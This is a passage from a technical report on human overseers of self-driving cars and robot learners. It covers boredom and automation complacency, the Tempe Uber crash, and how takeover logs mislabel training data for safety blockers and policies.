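Boredom is more likely to carry over. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people each search for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times. The T appeared in 10% of the searches for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the searches, the software asked whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity on misses. People reported their own mind wandering, though, and may have been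 more willing to admit it when they suspected they had made a mistake. Dewis and colleagues gave no feedback on accuracy, which should have reduced this bias.

If they are right, rare hazards and long watches cause much of their harm in the same way. A better policy produces fewer hazards, so the overseer has less reason to concentrate and is thinking about something else when the few remaining hazards arrive.

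### Trust in a system that rarely fails

*Automation complacency* is the tendency to monitor an automated system less closely because it usually works. An overseer's own experience can encourage it, but a laboratory session of an hour or two cannot show how months of trouble-free driving affect an overseer.

Suppose a car meets a hazard it needs help with once every 50 hours, and its overseer looks at a phone 10% of the time. The overseer will be looking at the phone during a hazard about once every 500 hours, or every three months of full-time work. If the car improves until it needs help once every 500 hours, and the overseer's phone use triples to 30% of the time, this will happen about once every 1,700 hours. The overseer now misses three times the share of hazards but has fewer close calls, so looking away seems safe in the overseer's experience.

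How long drivers look away may matter less than whether they are looking away when a hazard occurs. In *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving*, Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues (2016) gave people visual tasks of various lengths, then showed them a road scene and asked them to press a button if they saw a hazard. Time spent looking away did not affect how often or how quickly they detected imminent hazards. The researchers suggest that an imminent hazard in plain view captures attention by itself. This result is reassuring about drivers who look up in time, but it doesn't cover drivers who look up too late.

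### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car fitted with Uber's self-driving system killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. The operator in the driver's seat had been instructed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera that faced the operator. The table follows the board's 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

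| Time before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 s | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 2.6 s | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.2 s | Predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second | Still looking down |
| About 1 s | Still holding back | Looks up |
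| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and begins to slow gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. Phone records showed that she had been streaming a television programme. The car delayed braking for one second because Uber wanted to avoid violent braking for false alarms and relied on the operator to deal with emergencies. The car did not alert her when the delay began.

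The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and a rough calculation supports this. At 44 mph, the car had to start braking about 1.1 seconds before impact to stop in time, assuming the braking rate the Tempe police calculated for that road. Google's drivers took 0.83 seconds to respond to an alarm, so an operator who reacted as quickly would have needed about 1.9 seconds of warning. The operator looked up later than that, and then took about as long to act as an alert driver would.

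An engineer who hadn't noticed the crash might have used a script to turn this drive into training data at ten steps a second. The takeover came 0.02 seconds before the impact, so a script that marked only the takeover step as unsafe would have labelled every earlier step safe. If the danger began when the car first detected the pedestrian, about 56 steps were dangerous, and an 8-step window would still have left about 48 of them marked safe. If it began 1.9 seconds before the impact, when an alert driver would have had just enough time to stop, the same window would have left 11 of 19 marked safe. If the operator had looked up slightly later, there would have been no takeover before the impact and so no unsafe label.

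In practice, an engineer would label the seconds around a fatal crash by hand. Wrong labels are a more realistic worry in the rest of the drive. The operator looked away for long periods throughout the trip, and the 19 minutes of self-driving would yield about 11,400 steps, nearly all labelled safe. If another pedestrian had stepped clear just in time while she was looking down, the log would contain a near miss labelled "safe", and nobody would have a reason to check it.

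The NTSB ruled out fatigue and inexperience as factors, and described the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. A single crash cannot show how her attention had changed over months, or whether she would have watched more closely in a less reliable car. The NTSB also criticised Uber's supervision. The company could review recordings of its operators but rarely did. Less than five months before the crash, it had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019).

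### Why these misses do more harm than random ones

Suppose an early policy meets 60 hazards in a month, and an alert overseer misses 3 of them (5%). Later the improved policy meets 10 hazards in a month, and the overseer, now bored, again misses 3 (30%). Across both months the overseer has missed 6 of 70 hazards, or 8.6%.

The 8.6% average understates the problem for a blocker trained on this log, because the blocker will guard the later policy, and the overseer missed 30% of the hazards in the situations that policy meets. Using the average to correct the log would also make the policy look more improved than it is. The overseer took over for 7 hazards in the later month, so correcting for an 8.6% miss rate gives $7/(1-0.086)$, or 7.7 hazards, when there were really 10. For the early month, the same correction gives 62 instead of 60.

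A low blocker threshold could make up for random misses, but lapses are less evenly spread. For example, the three hazards missed in the later month might all be pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, because the overseer had stopped expecting them. That kind of hazard would then have only "safe" labels.

The policy learns to stop making the mistakes that the overseer corrects, but it gets no correction for those that nobody notices. Over months of training, the hazards the overseer overlooks will therefore tend to make up a growing share of those that remain. A fresh sample of driving from late in the project, labelled by an attentive person, is more useful for finding them than an equally large sample from the whole project.

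### Breaks, cameras and planted hazards

Good laboratory evidence supports giving people breaks. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline in vigilance, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in both detection and reaction speed. The decline sets in so early that a break every two hours would come too late to prevent most of it. But shorter shifts would probably not have prevented the Tempe crash, since the operator was distracted throughout the trip.

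A second overseer may catch some of what the first one misses. If each misses 30% of hazards independently, they both miss the same hazard 9% of the time. But two people on the same empty road are likely to be bored at the same time, so the real figure would be higher. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results for using two people in visual searches. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and began to monitor operators' attention in real time, which the NTSB described as a start on the problem.

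Attention monitoring can improve the labels even if it doesn't make the overseer more attentive. If a camera records where the overseer is looking, the engineer can leave steps without a takeover unlabelled when the overseer looks away from the road, much as TAMER makes no update when the trainer presses nothing. In the Tempe log, this would remove about 46 of the 56 steps between detection and takeover. An 8-step window would mark most of the remaining ten as unsafe, leaving two false "safe" labels instead of 48.

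A camera cannot detect whether someone is thinking about the road, though, and people's minds can wander while they face it. Knowing they are being filmed may not be enough either. In one search experiment that Becker and colleagues cite, filming people improved their detection overall but did not shrink the gap between rare and common targets.

Planted hazards give people something to find. Many airports project fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real luggage, tell screeners immediately when a threat they detected was fake, and use the results to track each screener's performance. Becker and colleagues tested the idea with 102 students who searched for a T that appeared in 10% of the images. When the researchers planted 50 extra images with a T and gave feedback on them, the students found a larger share of the real targets, without a noticeable increase in false alarms. *Individual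 differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier test of seven countermeasures by Wolfe and others found that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and that these raised false alarms.

The benefit depends on what the engineer plants. In a second experiment by Becker and colleagues, people searched for either a T or an O, and they detected each letter better the more often it appeared among the planted images. Eye tracking suggested that planted targets draw people's gaze to similar-looking items rather than making the search more thorough. Planting cars that cut in may therefore do little to help an overseer detect pedestrians, and hazards nobody has thought of are the hardest to plant.

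Planted hazards can also measure the miss rate, because the engineer knows when each one occurred. Ten planted hazards give only a rough estimate, since missing 3 of 10 is consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The estimate may also be too low, because planting makes hazards seem more common and people then watch more closely. On a public road, the engineer would have to simulate the hazards, for example on a display, and remove the resulting takeovers from the training data.

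### Letting the system ask for help

Another approach is to let the robot decide when it needs a person, so that nobody has to watch all the time. SafeDAgger, an early version, trained a classifier to predict when the robot's action would differ from the human's by more than a threshold, and gave the human control whenever the classifier predicted such a difference. Control often passed back and forth in short bursts.

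Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, measured the burden on the human as

$$B=L\cdot C+D,$$

where $C$ is the number of switches between robot and human, $L$ is the time each switch costs, and $D$ is the number of actions the human performs. Ten interventions of two actions each cost $20L+20$, while two interventions of ten actions each cost only $4L+20$. LazyDAgger therefore keeps the human in control until the robot's proposed action comes much closer to the human's than the threshold for asking requires. In three simulated tasks, it needed on average 60% fewer switches than SafeDAgger. The supervisor in those tasks was a program, which cannot be distracted by other work.

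ThriftyDAgger, also from 2021, requests help in novel or risky situations and limits the number of requests to a budget. Cai, Peng and Zhou, whose forecast display appeared earlier in this report, argue that uncertainty-based methods request help at the wrong times. In one of their examples, the car in front suddenly turned right and the overseer judged intervention necessary, but the policy's uncertainty stayed below the threshold for requesting help.

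Their alternative is the Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM), which learns when to ask from earlier interventions. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, describe how it works:

1. An expert watches the first two runs and takes over when needed.
2. The software trains a function $Q(s,a)$ to output −1 for the expert's action in each state where the expert took over, and +1 for the robot's action if it differs enough from the expert's.
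3. A second training loss spreads these scores back to earlier steps, so that a request can come before the mistake.
4. The robot asks for help when the score of its action is higher than 95% of the scores on its own past steps.
5. The expert stays in control until the two actions are close again, and training continues on the new data.

As the policy improves, its actions match the expert's more often and receive lower scores. In the MetaDrive driving simulator, each method could use up to 2,000 steps of the expert's time. AIM's policy reached its destination in 82% of test drives, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger, 61% for HG-DAgger and 84% for the expert.

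The comparison between AIM and HG-DAgger depends on whether watching counts as expert time. An HG-DAgger expert has to watch every step, so the budget covered 2,000 steps of driving, with the expert in control for about 900. AIM's budget covered 7,700 steps, with the expert in control for 1,900. AIM received about twice as many demonstrations, which is an advantage if watching is a burden on the expert. But the experts were neural networks that responded instantly and were never distracted. The experiment shows that AIM reduces monitoring, but it does not show whether tired people would give better labels under it.

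A person who has been doing something else also needs time to understand the situation. Hoque and colleagues assume that the robot can pause while it waits. That is usually true of a robot arm folding cloth, but not of a car travelling at 44 mph.

Relying on the robot to request help also leaves gaps in the labels, because the rule for requests determines which situations get labelled. When the robot drives on without asking, nobody has approved its actions, so those steps should count as unlabelled instead of safe. Suppose a robot meets 100 hazards. An overseer who watches constantly and has grown bored catches 70. If the robot instead requests help at 80 of the hazards, the overseer, alerted by the request, catches 95% of those, or 76. The total is better, but the other 20 hazards have no correct labels, and they are the ones the robot failed to recognise as a reason to ask. A blocker trained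 on the same data is likely to miss them too, and collecting more data under the same rule won't help.

Random checks are one way to find such hazards. If the software also sends a random 2% of all moments to a person, regardless of their scores, the person will label on average only one in 50 of the hazards that the rule overlooks. The engineer can give each one found a weight of 50 to make up for the rest. The person can do these checks on recordings, where a slow answer does no harm.

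## Takeovers for reasons other than safety

A bored overseer misses dangers, and the log records them as safe driving. Attentive overseers cause the opposite error when they take over and nothing is dangerous. Grabbing the wheel because the car has missed its exit looks the same in the log as grabbing it to avoid a cyclist.

### Why people take over

The table sorts the common motives, with invented examples, and gives the effect of marking the steps before each takeover as unsafe.

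| Motive | Example | Effect of the "unsafe" label |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | The car drifts towards a cyclist | Correct |
| Precaution | The car is about to pass a cyclist and may not leave enough room | Correct in some cases, a false alarm in others |
| Discomfort | The car brakes hard for a red light but stops in time | Marks firm braking as unsafe |
| Slowness | The car waits at a junction while several gaps go by | Marks waiting as unsafe |
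| Wrong route | The car stays in its lane and misses the exit | Marks ordinary lane-keeping as unsafe |
| Test procedure | The instructions require manual driving through the depot gate | Marks a place as unsafe |
| Courtesy | The overseer slows down to let a bus pull out | Marks keeping one's right of way as unsafe |
| Curiosity | The overseer wants to feel how the controls hand over | Marks an arbitrary moment as unsafe |

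One takeover can have several motives. An overseer may be impatient with a car that hesitates at a junction and also worry that someone will hit it from behind.

These false alarms do much more damage when they are situation-dependent than when they are random label noise. Suppose a log covers 100 hours at ten steps a second, or 3.6 million steps, and the engineer marks the eight steps before each takeover as unsafe. Forty takeovers out of curiosity produce 320 false labels. If the takeovers happen at arbitrary moments, about one step in 11,000 is falsely labeled, and a classifier that averages over similar driving will barely change. If they all happen at the depot gate, which the car approaches 50 times, 80% of the approaches carry an "unsafe" label, and a blocker trained on them will probably stop the car at the gate.

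Takeovers for slowness are a particular problem because they label cautious behaviour "unsafe". If the blocker's only response is to brake, blocking a car that is waiting at a junction changes nothing. If the policy has to choose another action, as in one of the Atari games described earlier, the blocker could push the car out into the junction.

### When progress stalls

The most detailed study of what prompts people to take over used a simulated robot arm. Teegavarapu and colleagues had eight people, all familiar with controlling robots remotely, supervise the arm while it learned three tasks that involved picking up or assembling objects. Each person supervised all three tasks, which gave 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. The participants watched two camera views and could take over with a hand-held controller.

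To judge the robot's behaviour, the researchers trained a reference policy for each task and used it to estimate $V^*(s)$, the value of a state, and $Q^*(s,a)$, the value of taking a particular action in that state. A state's value is higher the sooner the robot can finish the task from there. The estimated gap between the robot's action and the best available one was almost the same at takeovers as at other moments, although it should have been larger at takeovers if people were reacting to bad actions. Recent progress did differ, measured as $\Delta_t=V^*(s_t)-V^*(s_{t-k})$, the change in value over the last $k$ steps. Takeovers tended to follow stretches in which the value had levelled off or fallen.

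The researchers turned this into a model of when people intervene:

$$\Pr(\text{intervene at }t)=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{when }\Delta_t<\delta,\\ \beta & \text{when }\Delta_t\ge\delta.\end{cases}$$

The threshold $\delta$ sets how little progress counts as stalling, $\alpha$ is the chance of an intervention when the robot has stalled, and $\beta$ is the chance when it has not. Suppose the value shrinks by 1% for every step that remains. A robot 50 steps from its goal is then in a state with a value of about 0.61. After ten good steps the value is 0.67, a gain of 0.06. If the robot spends those ten steps fumbling with the object instead, the gain is zero. With $\delta$ at 0.03, the model predicts a takeover with probability $\beta$ after the good steps and $\alpha$ after the fumbling.

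The researchers tried windows of 1 to 32 steps and chose one setting for all tasks and people. On held-out data, the progress model flagged 61% of the interventions, and 17.5% of its flags were correct. A model based on the quality of a single action flagged 45%, with 11% of its flags correct, and random guessing at the true intervention rate scored 8% on both measures. Progress predicts interventions better than action quality does, but most of the progress model's flags are still wrong, so it can't be used to determine why any particular takeover happened.

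In a second test, the researchers checked whether the progress model could replace people when comparing learning algorithms. Four people supervised six algorithms on two tasks, and the researchers ranked the algorithms by their final success rate. Simulated overseers that followed the progress model produced the same ranking (a rank correlation of 1.0), while the other two models matched it less closely. Six algorithms can finish in 720 different orders, so the match is unlikely to be pure luck. However, the human ranking rests on one run per person, task and algorithm. Two of the six algorithms failed to learn much in the time allowed, so their order at the bottom may be partly chance, and two others were versions of the researchers' own method. The matching ranking is also little evidence of why people took over.

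The study has two larger weaknesses as evidence about why people take over. The protocol had participants intervene when the robot was failing or making too little progress, so the finding partly reflects the instructions. Late reactions could also produce some of the pattern. If the robot knocks an object away and the person takes over a second later, the action at the takeover may look ordinary even though the value has dropped over the preceding steps. Late reactions explain the drops in value better than the plateaus, where there was no single mistake to react to.

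Even so, the results are evidence against treating every takeover as a sign that the robot chose a worse action. By the reference values, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. Participants sometimes had a different method in mind, such as grasping an object from the left when the robot was going to grasp it from the right. $V^*$ measures only how soon the task will be done. Nothing in these tasks could hurt anyone, so the participants regularly intervened when there was hardly any danger to label.

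A blocker that judges one state and one action cannot represent impatience properly. For example, a car stops behind a delivery van, and the overseer lets it wait for 20 seconds before taking over. The camera image and the action are the same throughout, but the early steps count as safe and the last few as unsafe, so the blocker gets contradictory labels for the same input. Adding the last 20 seconds to the input would remove the contradiction, but the blocker would then learn to predict when people get impatient.

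An engineer might try to filter out takeovers unrelated to safety by discarding those that happened when the car had stopped making progress. This would remove the takeover of a car stuck behind a van, but it would also remove the takeover of a car stalled on a railway crossing, which was made for safety.

### Motives in California's disengagement reports

California's yearly disengagement reports, the source of the reaction times discussed earlier, were also supposed to explain why each disengagement happened. As of January 2025, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, the relevant section of the California Code of Regulations, covered disengagements in a car with a test driver when the technology failed or when safe operation required the driver to take immediate manual control. Companies had to state who started the disengagement, where it happened and what caused it, including factors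 such as weather, traffic, construction or a collision.

This wording did not require a report when a driver took over because of a wrong turn. But the *Final Statement of Reasons* for replacing the rule, from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions". Two companies that read the rule differently could have filed very different numbers for the same driving. The DMV says in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) that the reports are not designed for comparing companies.

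The DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement* (2026) that on 28 April 2026 the state had approved rules that abolish disengagement reports. The DMV accepted companies' argument that drivers often disengage for discretionary or routine reasons that don't indicate a failure. The companies stood to gain from reporting less, so their comments are weak evidence of how common such takeovers are.

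Under the new rules, set out in the *Order to Adopt*, a company must report each time a test driver takes over in response to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". This means a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving, including one that only degrades its performance. The reports are monthly, and the duty to file them begins 120 days after the regulations take effect. Each report must describe the cause using fixed categories:

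- a type of software or hardware issue
- the actions of other road users
- weather, road surface or traffic conditions, or construction
- loss of communication
- other emergencies, or collisions.

These categories record the circumstances of a takeover but not the driver's reason for it. A driver might take over at roadworks because the car is heading for a worker, because it has stopped and won't move, or because company policy requires manual driving there. The first two could both appear under "construction", and the third might not appear at all. It is also unclear whether the rule covers a car that works as designed but drives badly, for example by passing a cyclist too closely.

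The new reports should contain fewer routine takeovers than the old ones. They will also leave out precautionary takeovers from a car that was working normally, which are among the hardest cases for a blocker and so among the most useful to study. However, the DMV can ask a company for sensor data and camera footage from up to 30 seconds before a reported failure, which could help with labelling by letting a reviewer judge the danger without relying on the stated cause.

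### The missing outcome

Even a complete record of why people took over would not show whether the precautionary takeovers were necessary, because the log does not include what the car would have done if no one had intervened.

After a takeover, the log does not show what the car would have done on its own, so it is unclear whether the takeover prevented a crash or near miss. When the overseer does not intervene, the car keeps driving itself and the log records any crash or near miss, even if nobody noticed it at the time. Collecting more takeovers does not help, since each one lacks the same evidence.

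A good overseer prevents the crashes that a person can see coming, so the crashes that still happen are mostly of other kinds and give a distorted picture of which hazards matter. An engineer who checks takeover labels against actual crashes will find that no harm followed the successful takeovers, and may wrongly conclude that they were false alarms.

### Replaying the drive without the takeover

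*Counterfactual replay* estimates the missing outcome by simulating what the car would have done if the overseer had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) applied it to Waymo's cars around Phoenix, Arizona. The cars drove 6.1 million miles with a trained operator in 2019, and 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel between January 2019 and September 2020.

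1. The simulation starts with the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration just before the takeover. It feeds the recorded sensor data to the same version of the driving software that was in the car that day.
2. It runs for a few seconds and checks whether the simulated car overlaps with the recorded position of anyone else on the road.
3. If it does, a model of how people avoid collisions replaces that road user's recorded movements. The modelled person brakes or swerves after a certain response time, within the limits of what people can do.
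4. The simulation checks again for contact. If there is any, analysts estimate how severe it would have been from what was hit, how fast and at what angle.

Step 3 is necessary because other people respond to what the car does. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a Waymo car that slows for a pedestrian on the pavement. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again, so the driver behind never has to brake. If a replay used only the recorded movements, the Waymo car would slow down and the car behind would run into it. A real driver would probably have braked, so without step 3, a takeover for slowness would wrongly appear to have prevented a collision.

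The replays found 29 contacts that takeovers had prevented, and the cars were in 18 actual contacts. None of the 47 would be expected to cause severe or life-threatening injuries. The two groups were of very different kinds:

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, as when one car turns across another | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
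| Other | 2 | 4 |

In all 14 actual rear-end contacts, another vehicle hit the Waymo car, which an operator can do little to prevent. Angled collisions were rare among the actual contacts but made up nearly half of the contacts that takeovers prevented. Of the eight most severe events, in which an airbag went off or would have gone off, five were simulated.

Schwall and colleagues count every switch out of automated mode as a disengagement, whatever the reason, and say that "only a tiny fraction" were related to safety. More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact. If that share applies to the same miles, the 29 simulated contacts imply more than 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles. If an engineer labeled the steps before every disengagement as unsafe, well over 99% of the disengagements would contribute unsafe labels for situations that led to no contact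 in simulation.

Some of those labels may still be correct, because an action such as running a red light at an empty junction can be dangerous without causing a collision. Waymo also looks for near misses in its replays, but the published count covers only contacts.

The result also depends on how the simulation assumes other people respond. Waymo's published figures use a single response for each situation, although Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that real drivers vary. Suppose the car and the driver behind are both travelling at 15 metres per second, 12 metres apart. The car brakes to a stop, and the driver behind brakes equally hard after a delay of $\tau$ seconds. The driver behind needs $15\tau$ metres more than the car to stop, so they collide if $\tau$ is more than 0.8 seconds. A simulation with a fixed response time of 0.7 seconds would predict no collision, with 1.5 metres to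 spare. But if a quarter of drivers take longer than 0.8 seconds, the true risk is 25%. Running the simulation many times with different response times would reveal that risk, and the resulting probability could replace the hard label.

Replay may also miss contacts because the model of human behaviour is used only when the recorded paths overlap. If a driver would have reacted to the car by swerving into its path, but the recording shows that driver going straight, the first check finds no overlap and the simulation stops. The recorded sensor data also becomes less reliable as the simulated car moves away from where the real one was, which is one reason to limit a replay to a few seconds.

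Schwall and colleagues call such simulations informative but not definitive. Their models of human behaviour are proprietary, and Waymo is judging its own cars. Another Waymo study, *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, simulated past crashes between human drivers and warned that running a single simulation of each crash may give variable results. California's new rule requires companies to report system failures "irrespective of the results of simulations" that predict what would have happened.

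### Asking the overseer for a reason

An easier option is to have the overseer give a reason after each takeover. They could press one of a few buttons (a *reason code*), such as "danger", "precaution" or "other". This tells the engineer why the overseer took over, which a replay can't show. Reason codes also work in settings that are hard to simulate, such as a robot arm handling cloth.

Reason codes can also be wrong. An overseer who has just taken control of a moving car shouldn't be choosing from a menu, so they have to give the reason later, once the car is stable or the drive is over, when their memory is less fresh. An employee who took over out of impatience may record it as a precaution because that sounds more respectable, and a company that has to report safety problems may encourage overseers to choose "other". A short list of codes is probably better than a long one, because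 discomfort and precaution are hard to tell apart, even for the person who took over.

An honest answer can still be mistaken about the danger. The overseer who takes over to correct the route may not have seen the cyclist in the car's blind spot. Someone who reports danger may have misjudged a gap. Reason codes and replay fail in different ways, so it makes sense to compare them:

- If the overseer reports danger and the replay shows a contact, the label is "unsafe".
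- If the overseer gives a routine reason and the replay shows plenty of room, the steps before the takeover can count as safe.
- If the overseer reports danger but the replay shows no contact, it may have been a near miss, and a person should review the recording.
- If the overseer gives a routine reason but the replay shows a contact, either the takeover prevented a crash by accident or the simulation is wrong. This also needs a review, because a hazard that the overseer didn't notice is one for which the log probably has few correct labels.

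Reviewers can supply a reason for a takeover when the overseer gave none. Reuters reported in 2026 that Tesla employs hundreds of people to annotate video from customers' cars, including a team that focuses on near misses with pedestrians. Two former employees described clips in which drivers took over at the last second because the software had failed to recognise people in crosswalks. The motive in such clips is obvious, but it would be much harder to tell from video whether a driver who took over on an empty road was uncomfortable, lost or curious.

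### Whether precautionary takeovers should count as unsafe

After the engineer sets aside the routine takeovers, the precautionary ones remain. Suppose a log contains 200 takeovers and the overseers' accurate reasons for them. Ten were for danger, 30 were precautions and 160 were for other reasons. Three of the 30 precautions prevented a real danger, but nobody knows which three.

| Takeovers marked unsafe | Dangers marked safe | Safe situations marked unsafe |
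|---|---|---|
| Danger only | 3 | 0 |
| Danger and precaution | 0 | 27 |
| All 200 | 0 | 187 |

Marking all 200 as unsafe adds 160 false alarms and catches nothing more. Including the precautions is a closer decision, since it trades 27 false alarms for three missed dangers. That is worthwhile if a missed danger is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. In general, if a fraction $p$ of precautionary takeovers prevent real danger, it is better to mark them unsafe when

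$$\frac{c_m}{c_f}>\frac{1-p}{p},$$

where $c_m$ and $c_f$ are again the costs of a missed danger and a false alarm.

For a car, a contact could be far worse than an unnecessary stop. Waymo's replays suggest an upper limit of one contact per 1,000 disengagements of all kinds. Even at that rate, marking takeovers unsafe would be the better choice if a contact were more than 999 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, which is plausible for hitting a pedestrian but not for scraping a bumper. Precautionary takeovers should have a higher $p$ than disengagements in general, so the case for marking them unsafe is stronger than this.

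Another argument is that a person who takes over as a precaution has looked at the scene and could not be sure it would end well, so a blocker with no better view of the road has no basis for a more confident prediction. If the car then brakes unnecessarily, the passenger loses a few seconds.

This argument holds only if stopping is harmless, which is doubtful in traffic. The crash of the Waymo prototype and Uber's decision to delay emergency braking, both described earlier, show that unnecessary stops do harm. A blocker that stops often may therefore cause some crashes or lead engineers to weaken it. The cost $c_f$ should include both effects.

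False alarms from precautionary labels are also hard to discover. If an overseer is too cautious about cyclists, a blocker trained on their labels will stop the car near cyclists. The car then never completes the blocked manoeuvres, so it collects no evidence that they would have been safe. Adding the blocker's stops to the training data as "unsafe" examples would make this worse.

Using a probability as the label is a reasonable compromise where the engineer can estimate one. Labelling the steps before a precautionary takeover 0.1 instead of 1 trains the classifier to rate such situations as riskier than ordinary driving but less risky than a drift towards a cyclist. The engineer can then choose the blocker's threshold according to how disruptive stopping is. The estimate could come from replaying a random sample of precautionary takeovers in simulation, but it would be only as good as the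 simulation's assumptions about other drivers. Different situations also need separate estimates if, for example, most precautionary takeovers near parked cars are needless but many near schools are not.

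## What label errors do to policies trained on takeovers

Many projects use takeovers to improve the policy rather than to train a blocker. The effects of labelling errors then depend on how the policy learns. Imitation learning copies what the overseer did after taking over and can ignore the steps before it. Reinforcement learning turns the takeover into a penalty or a reward, which spreads to steps that nobody labelled.

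### Learning to rescue but not to avoid

Spencer and colleagues built a small example of what can go wrong when a policy copies only recoveries. A car starts at a fork. Turning right is fine, but turning left leads to a bad state, where the overseer takes over and shows that another left turn is the best way out. There are four possible policies, and each bad step or wrongly copied action carries a one-point penalty.

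| At the fork | In the bad state | Points for bad steps | Points for not copying the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 2 | 0 |
| Left | Right | 2 | 1 |
| Right | Left | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 0 | 0 |

HG-DAgger minimises only the last column, where three policies tie for best. One of them turns left at the fork and needs rescuing on every run. EIL also counts the points for bad steps, which leaves only the two policies that turn right.

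The example depends on the car having no demonstration of what to do at the fork. HG-DAgger normally starts from ordinary demonstrations, and a single one in which the overseer turned right would break the tie. The problem returns wherever demonstrations are sparse. In the drifting-car example, the overseer takes over 1.2 seconds after the drift begins, so the recovery data show how to swerve away from the van but not how to stop the drift. A policy trained on them may copy the overseer's delay along with the steering, drifting until the van looks as close as it did at the takeover and then swerving.

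The physical model car described earlier, which steered jerkily under HG-DAgger, showed a mild form of this. Each method started from the same very bad weights and one full demonstration, then was trained on a sharp right turn in runs of about 70 steps. Behavioural cloning was a baseline. The last two rows describe the policies after 24 rounds.

| | EIL | HG-DAgger | Behavioural cloning | Human |
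|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-driven steps until the car stopped colliding | 311 | 223 | Not reached in 1,680 | – |
| All steps until then | 1,120 | 560 | Not reached in 1,680 | – |
| Jerkiness of the steering | 0.0135 | 0.0217 | 0.0090 | 0.0114 |
| Mean distance from obstacles (m) | 0.396 | 0.437 | 0.341 | 0.675 |

HG-DAgger stopped colliding after half as many steps and kept slightly further from the walls. So on this corner, copying recoveries was enough to prevent collisions, but only the EIL car steered almost as smoothly as the human. The human drove 40% of the steps under HG-DAgger and 28% under EIL, which fits with EIL's car needing rescue less often. With one car, one corner and one person, the gap between 311 and 223 could easily be chance. The difference in jerkiness is more convincing because we would expect it from the imbalance in the data.

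Takeovers for reasons other than safety do less harm in imitation learning than in a blocker's training data. If the overseer takes over to catch an exit, the policy gets a good example of how to do that. Poor corrections are a bigger problem, because a policy that copies them accurately also copies their mistakes. In the robot-arm study described earlier, Teegavarapu and colleagues estimated that people's corrective actions left the robot about three times as many steps from finishing as the best action would have, compared with about twice as many for their ordinary demonstrations. Roughly 30% of the corrections moved the robot further from its goal.

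### Treating a takeover as a penalty

RLIF avoids copying the overseer. As *RLIF* points out, a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision has noticed a real problem, but slamming on the brakes is a poor lesson. It would be better for the car to avoid situations that call for it. RLIF therefore uses only the decision to take over, through the reward

$$r_t=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the overseer takes over at step } t+1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

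Training needs no reward other than a penalty on the last action before the takeover. The overseer's own steps also go into the training data, normally with a reward of zero, so the policy can learn from them without having to imitate them.

The overseer can therefore be a bad driver but has to be a decent judge. RLIF's model of the overseer makes this precise. Let $a$ be the policy's action, $a_h$ the action the overseer would take, and $Q^{\text{ref}}$ the overseer's private estimate of how well things will go after each action. Then

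$$\Pr(\text{takeover}\mid s)=\begin{cases}\beta & \text{if } Q^{\text{ref}}(s,a_h)>Q^{\text{ref}}(s,a)+\delta,\\ 1-\beta & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The tolerance $\delta$ is how much worse the policy's action must be before the overseer objects, and $\beta$ is how reliably they act on the objection. In the simulations, $\beta$ is usually 0.95, so the overseer misses 5% of bad actions and takes over on 5% of acceptable ones.

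These random errors do little damage. A bad action gets an average penalty of 0.95 and an acceptable one gets 0.05, so the policy still learns to prefer the acceptable one. The mathematical argument in *RLIF* needs only $\beta>0.5$. Errors that depend on the situation can make the policy prefer the bad action. Suppose impatient overseers take over 60% of the time when a car waits at a junction, but only 5% of the time when it pulls into a small gap, because the manoeuvre is over before they can react. Waiting then gets an average penalty of 0.6 and pulling out gets 0.05, so the policy will learn to pull out.

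*RLIF* also gives a bound on how far the trained policy $\tilde\pi$ can fall short of the best possible policy. Write $V$ for a policy's expected total reward on the real task, with later rewards discounted:

$$V^*-V^{\tilde\pi}\le\min\{V^*-V^{\text{ref}},\,V^*-V^{\text{exp}}\}+\frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

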